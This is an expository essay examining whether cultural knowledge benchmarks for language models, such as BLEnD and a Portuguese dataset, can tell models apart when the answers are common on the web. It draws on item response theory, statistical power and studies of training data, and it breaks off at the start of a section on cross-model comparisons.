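# Can cultural tests tell language models apart when their web training data contains the same material?

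## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may know the holidays and table manners of one country far better than those of another. Researchers measure this with cultural test datasets, which are lists of questions about the life of a particular group, each with one or more accepted answers. A model's score is the percentage of its replies that match an accepted answer. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, a paper for a May 2026 workshop on language resources, Branco, Silva and colleagues argued that most of these datasets serve their purpose poorly, which is to tell a model that fits a culture well from one that does not. They argued that this is because the material in the questions is all over the web, and every model has learned from the web.

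### How a cultural test works

One of their main targets is *BLEnD*, a dataset built by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024). They collected 500 question templates about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and put them to native speakers from 16 countries and regions, normally five people per question. One template reads "What is a common school cafeteria food in your country?" In South Korea, four people answered kimchi and three answered rice (each person could give up to three answers). A model's reply counts as correct if it matches any respondent's answer, so rice and kimchi score the same. The model's score for a country is the percentage of questions with a match, averaged over two prompts, one with the question alone and one that also tells the model to reply as a person from that country would. Questions that three or more respondents could not answer are excluded.

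BLEnD also has a multiple-choice version, in English only. The correct option is the answer with the most votes, and the wrong options are answers people elsewhere gave to the same question. For the most common herb or spice in Greek dishes, the choices are oregano (the Greek answer), black pepper (American), cumin (Chinese) and epazote (Mexican). In both versions, Myung and colleagues replace "your country" with the country's name before questioning a model, so every question names the country it is about.

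A model's ability to answer a question depends first on its training. Developers give it a very large body of text, much of it scraped (copied automatically) from public web pages, and adjust its internal settings until it predicts well how a text continues. The model learns facts in the process. If many pages mention kimchi together with Korean school lunches, for example, it becomes likely to produce the word "kimchi" in that setting. A fact's web exposure is how often and how fully it appears in the training text.

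A second team can then train a finished model further on text chosen for one language or country. The original is called the base model, and the result is called an adapted model. Gervásio, for instance, is Meta's Llama adapted to European Portuguese. Adapting a model costs far less than building one from scratch, so universities and public bodies can afford it.

Developers have a commercial reason to care about the outcome. Myung and colleagues warn that wrong or stereotyped answers about daily life can offend many users. Governments often want what Branco and colleagues call cultural, linguistic or digital sovereignty, which roughly means keeping some control over the technology through which a country's language and culture now pass. Some of the funding for their work was public, from Portugal's recovery plan and the European Union's Digital programme. A ministry that pays for an adapted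 model will want to know whether the adaptation made the model any more Portuguese, and a test score is the obvious evidence to ask for. If the argument is right, most existing tests would give much the same score whether or not it did.

### What "cultural alignment" means

These tests are meant to measure a property usually called cultural alignment, but researchers do not agree on what it is. Branco and colleagues define it as a model's ability to "know, acknowledge, handle, deliver, respect and/or support" whatever a group considers its own culture. The group may be a nation, a town or the fans of a club. The "and/or" leaves open which of these abilities a model must have. A model can know what Portuguese families eat at Christmas and still assume that someone asking in Portuguese about Christmas dinner means turkey. Branco and colleagues note that people talking to a chatbot do not add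 "in Spain" to their questions, and they consider what a model assumes by default crucial to its alignment. On this reading, a model is aligned with a culture to the extent that it knows, respects and by default adopts what the group regards as its own.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as aligned if its responses in culturally sensitive situations match the distribution of value judgments in the community. If a community is split on what a grown child owes an ageing parent, for example, an aligned model should reflect that split. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) focuses on norms, the standards of conduct that a society approves or disapproves of. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) cites a broader definition, that a system should "mirror the collective beliefs, values, and norms of specific user groups",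 and criticises researchers for usually assuming such definitions rather than justifying them.

The differences affect which questions go into a test. Yao and colleagues discarded every candidate question that objective facts or rules could settle. Branco and colleagues told their question writers to write only factual questions with a single correct answer. Each team would reject most of the other's dataset, though both say they are working on cultural alignment.

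A useful map of the disagreement comes from AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, who examined 20 datasets and sorted them by the idea of culture behind them:

- **Knowledge**: culture as facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall, such as foods and holidays.
- **Preference**: culture as shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys.
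- **Dynamics**: culture as something people do in a particular setting, where the right words depend on who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion.
- **Bias**: culture as it shows up in stereotypes, with the aim of finding and reducing harmful output.

They found that most of the prominent datasets rest on knowledge or preference. The web argument is aimed at tests of knowledge, and Branco and colleagues object to tests of preference for a different reason. Surveys sort people by class and education, while a culture in their sense is shared across those groups, as the love of fado music is in Portugal. They also argue that a survey-based approach implies that a model can handle one culture at best. The fado example shows that surveys miss something. The second point is weaker, since a researcher can tell the model which country to answer for and repeat the survey for each country. Yao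 and colleagues report that naming the culture in this way brings a model's answers closer to the community's.

### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and conclusions, the case against knowledge tests runs as follows.

1. The people who write cultural datasets take their questions mostly from encyclopedic facts, high culture or tourist clichés.
2. This material is on the web.
3. Developers train every model on text from the web.
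4. So every model has the same knowledge of this material.
5. So scores on these datasets cannot show which model is better aligned with the culture.

The tourist clichés come from BLEnD. Branco and colleagues single out the question "What do people do to celebrate New Year's Day in Greece?" It asks for a generalisation about Greeks that no fact could settle, and they think such questions encourage answers that an outsider would find picturesque. Different Greeks may also give different and equally good answers. BLEnD's data support this last point, since the most popular answer to a question received on average only 3.16 votes out of five. Myung and colleagues did, however, warn their question writers against very stereotypical topics.

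Questions about encyclopedic facts and high culture have almost the opposite problem, because they have definite answers that anyone can look up. Branco and colleagues list art masterpieces, novelists and Nobel laureates under high culture, and the web covers all of these fairly well. They add that some of the encyclopedic material is not culture at all. For example, many Portuguese people live in buildings of three to seven floors, but nobody in Portugal regards that as part of being Portuguese.

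They put trivia from web forums and the news in much the same category. Their examples are questions from *CaLMQA*, a dataset by Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024): which of two Korean foreign-language high schools is harder to get into, why an Indian rocket failed to deliver its satellite, and where Sleeping Beauty mountain is and what it does for tourism. Such knowledge is more recent and more fleeting than a list of laureates, but a question copied from a public forum is already on the web, often with its answer underneath. The mountain question is a weaker example because it is in Balochi, one of twelve languages for which Arora and colleagues hired native speakers to write the questions. They did so because those languages have so little text online.

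Branco and colleagues criticize other datasets for reasons other than the web argument. They think tests of *taarof*, the Persian ritual of politeness, and tests made up of proverbs are too narrow to represent a whole culture. They also object to the local names in a set of questions about the Basque Country, because the names reveal which culture the question is about.

### The outsider's view

Another complaint is about who chooses the topics of the questions. Myung and colleagues gathered questions from native speakers of every country in BLEnD, turned them into templates and used the same templates for every country. As a result, one entry asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. Branco and colleagues find it odd that a test of many cultures consists mostly of the same questions with the country's name changed. They make the same criticism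 of datasets whose writers start from a fixed list of topics, such as history, food and holidays, and fill it in for each country. These writers take their topics from outside the culture and approach every culture from the same angle.

Respondents to BLEnD could mark a question as not applicable to their culture, which helps with some questions that fit a culture poorly but not with questions that were left out. Myung and colleagues removed questions that could apply to only one country, including those with a proper name from a single country, so that they could compare countries on the same questions. That aim is sensible, but the filter removes questions about things that people might regard as theirs alone.

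This complaint does not depend on the web argument. Insiders could write questions about their own customs whose answers still appear on thousands of web pages. Their test would be authentic but, if the web argument holds, useless for comparing models. Questions written by outsiders might separate models very well while measuring something the group does not care about.

### An earlier form of the worry

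The suspicion that web material makes weak tests predates the 2026 paper. In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noted that many automatically generated datasets rely on Wikipedia and similar sources, and that these "could be less effective since scraped web sources have been used directly on training". They also objected to topics fixed in advance, which can miss what is specific to a region, so they asked people to write questions from their own daily experience. Myung and colleagues (2024) made the related point that datasets drawn from Wikipedia leave out ordinary life, such as what people keep in their backyards.

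Both teams thought the problem lay in where the questions came from, and expected to avoid it by asking people instead of copying pages. Branco and colleagues doubt that a question's source matters if the answer is on the web anyway. They count both BLEnD and CulturalBench among the datasets that fall short, although their stated reason for those two has more to do with generalisations and stereotypes than with web exposure.

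### Which steps are facts and which are inference

Three of the claims here are empirical, and evidence could overturn any of them: dataset writers draw on this kind of material, the material is on the web, and developers train their models on web text. The claim about training is the safest, though developers collect different parts of the web and filter them differently. The claim that the material is online is close to true by definition for Nobel laureates but much less certain for everyday habits. Myung and colleagues built BLEnD on the opposite assumption, that for most countries the training text does not contain the answers.

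The step to equal knowledge is an inference, and it looks like the weakest part of the argument. Branco and colleagues write that the same amount of encyclopedic knowledge "is available to every model", but a model may not learn everything available to it. A small model may fail to retain what a large one learns from the same pages, and both may fail to retain a fact that appears on three pages. An adapted model has also read extra text about its country, so the argument holds only if that text added almost nothing the test can detect. The inference therefore depends on an empirical claim that can be checked.

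Branco and colleagues also state their conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In their introduction, they write that the power of such datasets to discriminate between models "vanishes". In their review of individual datasets, they call it "meager", or not as strong as it could be. A single web-based dataset that reliably separated aligned models from the rest would refute the stronger version. Testing the weaker version requires a better dataset for comparison, which is why they built Tuguesice-PT, a dataset for Portugal.

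Neither version works if alignment is only knowledge of the material in the questions. Models with the same knowledge would then be equally aligned, and a test that gave them equal scores would be right. For either version to work, the models must differ in something the questions do not test, perhaps knowledge of facts that are rarely written down, or the culture a model assumes when a prompt does not specify one. Even then, "cannot show" could mean that the models all get similar scores, or that their scores differ for a reason unrelated to culture, such as one model being better at answering questions in general.

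## What it means for a test to discriminate between models

Branco and colleagues judge the discriminative power of datasets by different signs in different places. They call one dataset weak because its best model already scores above 75% and the others follow closely. For their own Portuguese dataset, they point to the gap between adapted models and their base models. A dataset can do well by one of these signs and badly by the other, and the phrase has at least five meanings:

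- spread of scores: how far apart the models' scores lie
- item discrimination: how well success on a single question (an "item") goes with success on the whole test
- a known-groups gap: different scores for models that are already known to differ in the trait
- independence from general ability: score differences that remain once some models' advantage at nearly everything is set aside
- a gap larger than sampling error: a difference that would probably survive a fresh draw of similar questions

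A ministry that has paid for an adapted model needs a measure of the known-groups gap. Published lists of scores are the easiest evidence to find, but they show only the spread.

### Spread and item discrimination

Art history is a useful example of how these meanings differ, since it is high culture that the web covers well. In *EduArt*, Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) tested twelve models on 871 questions from Italian school exercises and American high-school exams. Scores on the ordinary multiple-choice questions ranged widely, from 28.6% to 96.5%. Item discrimination, measured as the correlation between answering a question correctly and the total score, was also high. They counted 0.30 or above as good, and these questions averaged 0.608, the highest of seven formats.

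The five best models all scored between 94% and 97%, with overlapping margins of error. The questions separated weak models from capable ones but could not rank the capable ones. All twelve models correctly answered the same 40 of the 871 questions, so those 40 did not help distinguish between them.

Differences reappeared when the format changed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple choice but 23.9% when filling in blanks without a list of options. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having knowledge and being able to use it are distinct capabilities. However, the blanks came from different exercises, so harder material may explain some of the drop.

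Item discrimination also has a serious weakness for cultural tests, because it measures each question against the test's own total score. If that total mostly reflects general ability, a question rates well when it tracks general ability. Suppose a small Portuguese model knows a local custom that much larger general models do not. A question about that custom would have low or even negative item discrimination, because the models that get it right do badly on the other questions. A researcher who pruned the dataset by this statistic would remove the question that detects the cultural difference.

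### The item response formula

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives a more exact account of what a question can detect. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its two-parameter version to language models:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers the question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. Theta (θ) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 27% of the time. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. Statisticians call a(θ − b) the logit.

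Researchers estimate these numbers by collecting a table of right and wrong answers from many models and finding the values that best fit it. Hofmann and colleagues used the results of 102 models from a public leaderboard and found that many of the questions with low discrimination had errors in the answer key. They also use a standard result of the theory, that a question gives the most information about a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty. A question that a model is nearly certain to get right therefore gives very little information about that model.

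A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination and estimates only difficulty. Both versions assume that one number sums up a model's ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that this makes the model with the higher θ more likely to answer each question correctly. Real models do not follow such a fixed ordering. Two of the models they examined differed by only seven correct answers on 5,761 reasoning questions, but one was better at the order of adjectives and the other at logical deduction. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that the one-number formula cannot detect that its single ability mixes separate ones.

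### Adding a cultural trait

For a cultural test, the natural remedy is to give each model two abilities, general and cultural:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_g θ_g + a_c θ_c − d)))

Here θ_g is the language model's general ability and θ_c is its standing on the cultural trait. The weights a_g and a_c set how much the question depends on each, and d sets its overall difficulty. This is a two-trait case of the multidimensional models that *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes, in which every question has a weight for every ability. A related design, the bifactor model, assumes that the general and specific traits are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this unlikely for real capabilities, and it would be risky to assume here, since a language model that learns more from its training text will probably learn more about Portugal too.

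Suppose a_c is zero for every question in a test. With a_g = 1 and d = 0, three models with general abilities of −2, 0 and 2 would score 12%, 50% and 88%. The scores would be widely spread and item discrimination would look good, but the scores would contain no information about culture, because swapping the models' cultural traits would not change any score.

On most tests, models' scores differ mainly because the models differ in general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. These were not cultural tests, but the results make general ability the first explanation to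 consider when models score differently on a new cultural dataset.

Psychologists treat this as a matter of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Part of this is convergent validity, which means that a test of Portuguese culture should agree with other good measures of the same thing, such as the judgment of Portuguese readers. Another part is discriminant validity, which requires that scores not correlate with unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Despite the similar name, this is different from discriminative power.

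*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defines the discriminant requirement as no correlation with abilities that are distinct in theory. That seems too strict for cultural knowledge, because better models will tend to have more of it. A fairer requirement is that cultural scores differ between models of equal general ability. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the interfering ability separately and adjusting for it. Some datasets make this easy. For example, the second half of the Basque dataset covers global topics, so researchers can measure the correlation between local and global scores.

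### Two ways web exposure could hide a difference

The two-trait formula also shows what the web argument would have to mean. Suppose two models have the same general ability, but one is one unit higher on the cultural trait, and a_c is either 1 or 0.

| Questions | Logits of the two models | Expected scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy, dependent on the cultural trait | 5 and 4 | 99.3% and 98.2% | 1.1 points |
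| Middling, dependent on the cultural trait | 0.5 and −0.5 | 62% and 38% | 24 points |
| Very easy, independent of the cultural trait | 5 and 5 | 99.3% and 99.3% | 0 |
| Middling, independent of the cultural trait | 0.5 and 0.5 | 62% and 62% | 0 |

The models differ by the same amount in the top two rows, but the very easy questions shrink a gap of 24 points to about one. Heavy web exposure could produce this ceiling effect. If thousands of pages name the first king of Portugal, every model will identify him correctly, so the question can't distinguish a model with deeper knowledge of the country.

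Web exposure could also give models equal but incomplete knowledge. Suppose a few hundred pages describe a set of regional dishes, and every model learns about 60% of the facts from them. All the models then score around 60%, whether or not anyone has adapted them to Portugal. The test looks challenging because the models could still gain 40 points, but it separates them no better than if they had all scored 100%.

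A high top score is therefore evidence of a ceiling for the strongest models, but the test may still separate weaker ones. A low top score rules out a ceiling, but the models may still have equal partial knowledge. Branco and colleagues remark that the same encyclopedic knowledge is available to every model, which suggests equal knowledge. They also criticize individual datasets by citing high scores, which are evidence of a ceiling.

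If all the models score near the maximum, harder questions, or the same questions without answer options, can move the test away from that ceiling. But if the models have equal, partial knowledge of the material, these changes only lower all their scores together, and the test needs different material that some models know better than others.

Models of different sizes are unlikely to have exactly equal knowledge. More plausibly, scores rise with size and general ability, but an adapted model and a general model of the same size score about the same. Scores on the dataset would then vary widely without discriminating between models on cultural knowledge. To detect this, researchers have to hold general ability roughly constant, which is why they compare matched pairs.

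### Models that are known to differ

If a matched pair of models gets the same score, either the test missed a cultural difference or there was none to find, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. Failing to separate the two models therefore counts against the test only if there is independent evidence that they differ in the trait being tested.

Training history is the usual evidence that two models differ. Branco and colleagues count the Gervásio models as specialised for Portuguese, and their base models as not, because the Gervásio models were trained further. This shows that somebody tried to change the model, but not how much its knowledge of Portugal changed, since further training might improve its grammar and vocabulary and teach it hardly anything about the country. A blind comparison would be stronger evidence. Portuguese readers could judge the two models' answers to everyday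 questions without knowing which model wrote which.

A second test can also supply the evidence. If a new dataset shows a large gap between two models and an old one shows none, the new dataset has detected a difference that the old one missed. That counts against the old dataset only if the difference is cultural. The models might instead differ in fluency, or in how often they give short answers that an automatic scorer can match. It would be circular to use the gap to prove both that the models differ culturally and that the new dataset measures culture.

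Experimental scientists handle this with controls, and some evaluators of language models have begun to do the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method by Kaplan that includes two controls. The null test compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must be noise. The positive control compares conditions known to differ, and the method should find the difference. For a cultural test, a researcher could make a positive control by training a copy of a model on several hundred facts about Portuguese life and checking whether its score rises. A higher score would show that the test responds to such knowledge, but not that Portuguese people would call that knowledge their culture.

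### How many questions a gap needs

Even a real difference can disappear in the noise of a short test. The questions in a dataset are a sample of the many that its writers could have asked, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. Statisticians plan for this with the idea of power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends choosing the smallest difference worth detecting and working out from it how many questions a test needs. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true scores, written as proportions, the usual approximation is

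n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, and the 0.84 to 80% power. When both models score near 50%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a gap of 5 points then requires 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 questions per model. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points takes over 6,000.

By the same formula, detecting the 24-point gap between the two imaginary models takes about 60 questions. Detecting the 1.1-point gap at the ceiling takes about 1,500. A ceiling therefore makes the test far less efficient, though enough easy questions would in principle still reveal the difference. Adding questions does not help if the answers do not depend on the cultural trait.

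Cultural datasets written by hand are often much smaller than this. The two datasets in the Portuguese experiment have 327 and 232 questions. For scores near 50%, they can reliably detect gaps of about 11 points or more and 13 points or more, respectively, but three of the experiment's four gaps between adapted and base models are under 2 points.

These figures treat the two models' answers as independent, as if each model had answered its own random set of questions. In practice, both answer the same questions, some of which are hard for both. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 20% of the test, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 620 questions instead of 1,570. An adapted model and its base model probably agree on most answers, so pairing should help a good deal.

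Pairing requires each model's result on every question, but many developers publish only totals. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) therefore had to use the weaker, unpaired comparison when it re-examined published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it could not distinguish the models in three of the eight neighbouring pairs in the ranking, where the gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. A paired analysis might have separated some of them.

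Few benchmark papers make such checks. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Papers that do report uncertainty may understate it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation procedures are 40% to 60% too small.

Sampling error matters to the web argument because it can produce a small gap in favour of an adapted model or hide a real one. If two models each score near 50% on 232 questions, and their answers are not paired by question, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 9 points in either direction. An observed gap of 1 point is then compatible with a true gap of 10. To show that a dataset can no longer discriminate between models, a researcher needs models that are known to differ and a margin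 of error narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter.

### Item response studies of cultural and translated questions

No one appears to have published a two-parameter item response analysis of a cultural dataset, so there are no estimates of which cultural questions separate models sharply, or of how much each question depends on a cultural trait rather than general ability.

The closest work is *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a Rasch model to the answers of roughly 80 language models in 13 languages. The cultural questions came from regional exams and similar sources, and native speakers kept only those specific to the culture. Each model answered these questions, and others that needed no local knowledge, in both the local language and English. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the gap between the two languages on the neutral questions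 from the gap on the cultural ones, to remove the effect of being better at English.

After subtracting general proficiency, the study found that the remaining score favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language it reports, including many where the raw cultural score was higher in English. General proficiency had hidden a difference in access to cultural knowledge. This is good evidence that raw scores can mislead, and the subtraction is a practical way to separate proficiency from access to cultural knowledge. But the study compares two languages within the same model, and the Rasch formula gives all questions the same discrimination, so the study cannot show which questions best separate a culturally aligned model from another.

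A two-parameter study would face a shortage of models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the precision of estimates for individual questions depends mainly on how many distinct models answer them, and that tens or hundreds of models give much rougher estimates than the large samples in human testing. Asking one model the same question again does not count as adding another model. To estimate a cultural weight, researchers would also need many models that differ in their knowledge of one culture. Zhang and colleagues evaluated only five adapted models, spread over four languages.

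The available evidence suggests that translating the questions that discriminate well in English would not produce questions that discriminate well in other languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about a hundred models translated versions of two benchmarks, one of school mathematics in eleven languages and one of academic knowledge in seven, and fitted the formula separately for each language. Difficulty carried over moderately well, with an average correlation between languages of nearly 0.5, but the average for discrimination was about 0.10. Knowing that a question separates models sharply in one language therefore barely helps predict whether it will do so in another.

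Noisy estimates could produce such a low figure, so Dhar and colleagues measured the noise on the mathematics questions. They split the models randomly into two halves and estimated discrimination separately in each half, using the same language. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61. Noise therefore accounts for some of the disagreement between languages, but a standard correction for it, dividing 0.10 by 0.61, still gives less than 0.2.

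Neither benchmark was cultural, and both were translated from English. The models were also small by current standards, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Applying the result to cultural questions is therefore an extrapolation, though there are reasons to expect them to carry over no better. On the academic benchmark, even difficulty carried over less well in the non-scientific subjects than in science and medicine. Moving a BLEnD template from one country to another also changes the language, the correct answer, and the amount of web text from which a model could have learned that answer.

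A translated test may still separate models by its total score, since different questions may separate them in each language. But evidence that a test discriminates between models applies only to the language version that was tested. Researchers who translate a cultural dataset into Portuguese therefore have to test the Portuguese questions again, on models known to differ in their knowledge of Portugal.

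## What studies of training data show about cultural material on the web

A fact that appears on the web may not appear in a model's answer, because developers filter the pages they scrape, the model learns only part of what is left, and it recalls only part of what it has learned. Branco and colleagues infer that models with equal access to material have equal knowledge of it, which holds only if filtering, learning and recall affect the models in similar ways.

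Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers study public collections of web pages or the few models whose training text is open. Of these models, they usually choose OLMo, a family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Most of these studies use the version with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### How much of the training text is about culture

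For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The labels follow the four ideas of culture in AlKhamissi and colleagues' map (knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias). Another label, "general culture", covers items with cultural content that fit none of the four.

The datasets come from different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict web text. Developers then train it on much smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and reason through problems.

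| Dataset | Use in training | Items labelled | Share labelled cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web pages | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Following instructions | 1.5 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning which answers people prefer | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues report that the share of texts mentioning something cultural falls steadily from one training stage to the next, although their totals show a higher share in the preference data than in the instruction data. Part of the drop comes from mathematics, which rarely mentions culture and makes up 42% of the instruction prompts and 89% of the reasoning prompts. But the share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88% of web pages to 49% of instruction prompts. Length may explain some of this, because the labelling model read whole web pages but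 only the prompts in the later datasets, and longer texts are more likely to mention culture.

These figures support the web argument's premise that if a model learns about a culture at all, it probably does so mainly from web text. The type of material also fits the argument, since most of the cultural items in every dataset are facts or general references, and most cultural tests ask about these. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the prevalence of such items in the data is why models do better on cultural trivia than on questions about unspoken preferences or social situations.

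The 65% figure is rough. The label is broad, since the instructions to the labelling model count an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding as general culture. The sample also heavily overrepresents small languages relative to the full collection, because it has 100,000 English pages and 10,000 in each other language.

People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Three native speakers labelled 100 prompts in each of English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two written forms of Chinese. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the culture label, agreement among the human annotators ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. The model's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61, and was 0.27 in English. By a common rule of thumb, anything below about 0.67 is unreliable.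 The check used prompts written by volunteers, not web pages, and did not cover Portuguese. A fall from 65% to under 1% is too large for labelling errors to explain, but the true share for web pages could easily be 50% or 80%.

CulturaX contains only the text left after its makers cleaned and filtered several web crawls, so these figures cannot show how much cultural material the filters removed. Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) remark in *No Culture Left Behind* that important cultural elements often disappear when researchers process large, noisy collections of text, but they do not measure the loss. There is less evidence about filtering than about any other step between the web and a model's answer. Researchers could test its effect directly by labelling the cultural material in the same crawl before and after applying each developer's filters.

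### Which places the text describes

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, but the great majority appear far less.

Sahu and colleagues found the same long tail in cultural text. Among the 50 most common places in their CulturaX sample, only one is in Africa and one in South America. India comes first, probably in part because it has many languages and the sample took the same number of pages from each. The place labels are more reliable than the culture label because human agreement on them was 0.71 or higher in every language except Korean.

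The split within Portuguese matters most for the experiment that Branco and colleagues offer as proof. Of the Portuguese cultural pages with a place label, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. Portugal has more pages per person, since Brazil's population is roughly twenty times larger. But a model learns from the total text, which has about seven cultural pages on Brazil for every one on Portugal, in nearly the same language.

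Developers cannot easily correct this by choosing a different part of the collection. *Fostering the Ecosystem of Open Neural Encoders for Portuguese* (2024) notes that CulturaX and a similar collection, OSCAR, do not separate European from American Portuguese. The paper describes Albertina, a family of models that analyse text rather than write it. For the European Portuguese versions, the developers added three collections of text from the European and Portuguese parliaments. Parliamentary debates are a good source of European Portuguese, but they probably contain little about what people eat at Christmas. Extra national text can therefore improve a model's command of the language variety without teaching it much about everyday life.

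Portugal's share of the web is the same whoever scrapes it, so the long tail is consistent with the claim that the same material is available to every model. But models are most likely to differ on facts that appear on only a few pages, because one developer's filter may delete most of those pages while another's keeps them.

### How frequency affects what a model can recall

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked how OLMo-7B learned facts during training. They tested copies of the model saved at different points in training, using 1,197 general facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. To estimate how often each fact appeared in the training data, they counted the documents that mention both of its parts, such as France and Paris.

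The model was much more likely to recall facts that appeared often in its training data. Near the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts after 50,000 training steps and gained very little over the next 350,000.

The high correlation is for average recall at each level of frequency, and frequency predicts recall of individual facts less well. Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, a cutoff of 108 documents classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalls about 80% of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would be almost as accurate.

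The model recalled some facts that were rare in a language, which Liu and colleagues attribute mostly to transfer from English. This happened mainly with questions that have few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on. Lucky guesses are also more likely on such questions, although the model's internal representations of the rare facts it recalled were closer to their English versions than were those of the rare facts it got wrong. Transfer would probably help less with a local custom that has no well-known English name.

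The counts are approximate. *LMEnt* (2025) notes that searching for exact strings misses the same information when it is worded differently. A document can also contain two names without stating the fact that links them.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) similarly traced a model's answers about food and clothing to its training data. They had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture was probably eating or wearing, 300 times for each of 110 cultures. They then searched the training text for each dish or garment the model had named. Their method, MEMOED, counts an item as memorised for a culture if an unusually large share of the documents mentioning the item link it to that culture. By this rule, the model had memorised miso soup for Japan but had not memorised chicken for any particular culture.

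Cultures with more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had at least one memorised food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one memorised garment for only 45. On average, memorised items made up only about 4% of its responses about food and under 1% of those about clothing, because the model mostly defaulted to things like rice and jeans. The share varied widely, however, and was 42% for Mexican food.

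This is the most direct evidence that a model's cultural knowledge depends on the amount of text about the culture. However, some of the correlation may come from the method, because the test for memorisation itself relies on counting documents. Also, a model whose completions never mention a Trinidadian dish might still name one if asked. Li and colleagues got consistent results with a later version of OLMo-7B, but they did not test any other family of models.

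Language models do not always recognize a name better when it appears more often in web text. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out the name of a dish, place or person from a short passage, in Arabic and in English. The models included multilingual ones, such as Llama 3.3, Aya 23 and Qwen 2.5, and some built or adapted for Arabic, such as JAIS and AceGPT. Most of these models' training text is secret, so Naous and Xu estimated how often each name appeared in it from mC4, a public collection of web pages.

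Accuracy was generally best on Arab names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in the training data. It was lower for some kinds of very rare names, and it fell again, especially in Arabic, for names that appeared more than a million times. Ambiguity seems to cause this second drop. For example, the name of the dish makloube is also the ordinary Arabic word for "flipped". The largest models barely reached 70% on common place names with a second meaning, while most models came close to 90% on those without one.

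The passage in this task contains the answer, so a model can succeed without any prior knowledge of makloube. The results therefore do not contradict the finding that models recall frequent facts better. But they show that a count of pages containing a word can overstate how much text about a piece of culture a model was trained on, since many of the pages may use the word in its other sense.

### Do different models learn the same public facts?

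Studies of a single model can show that exposure to material in training affects what the model learns, but they can't show that two models learn different amounts from the same web data. To show that, researchers have to test several models on the same public facts.

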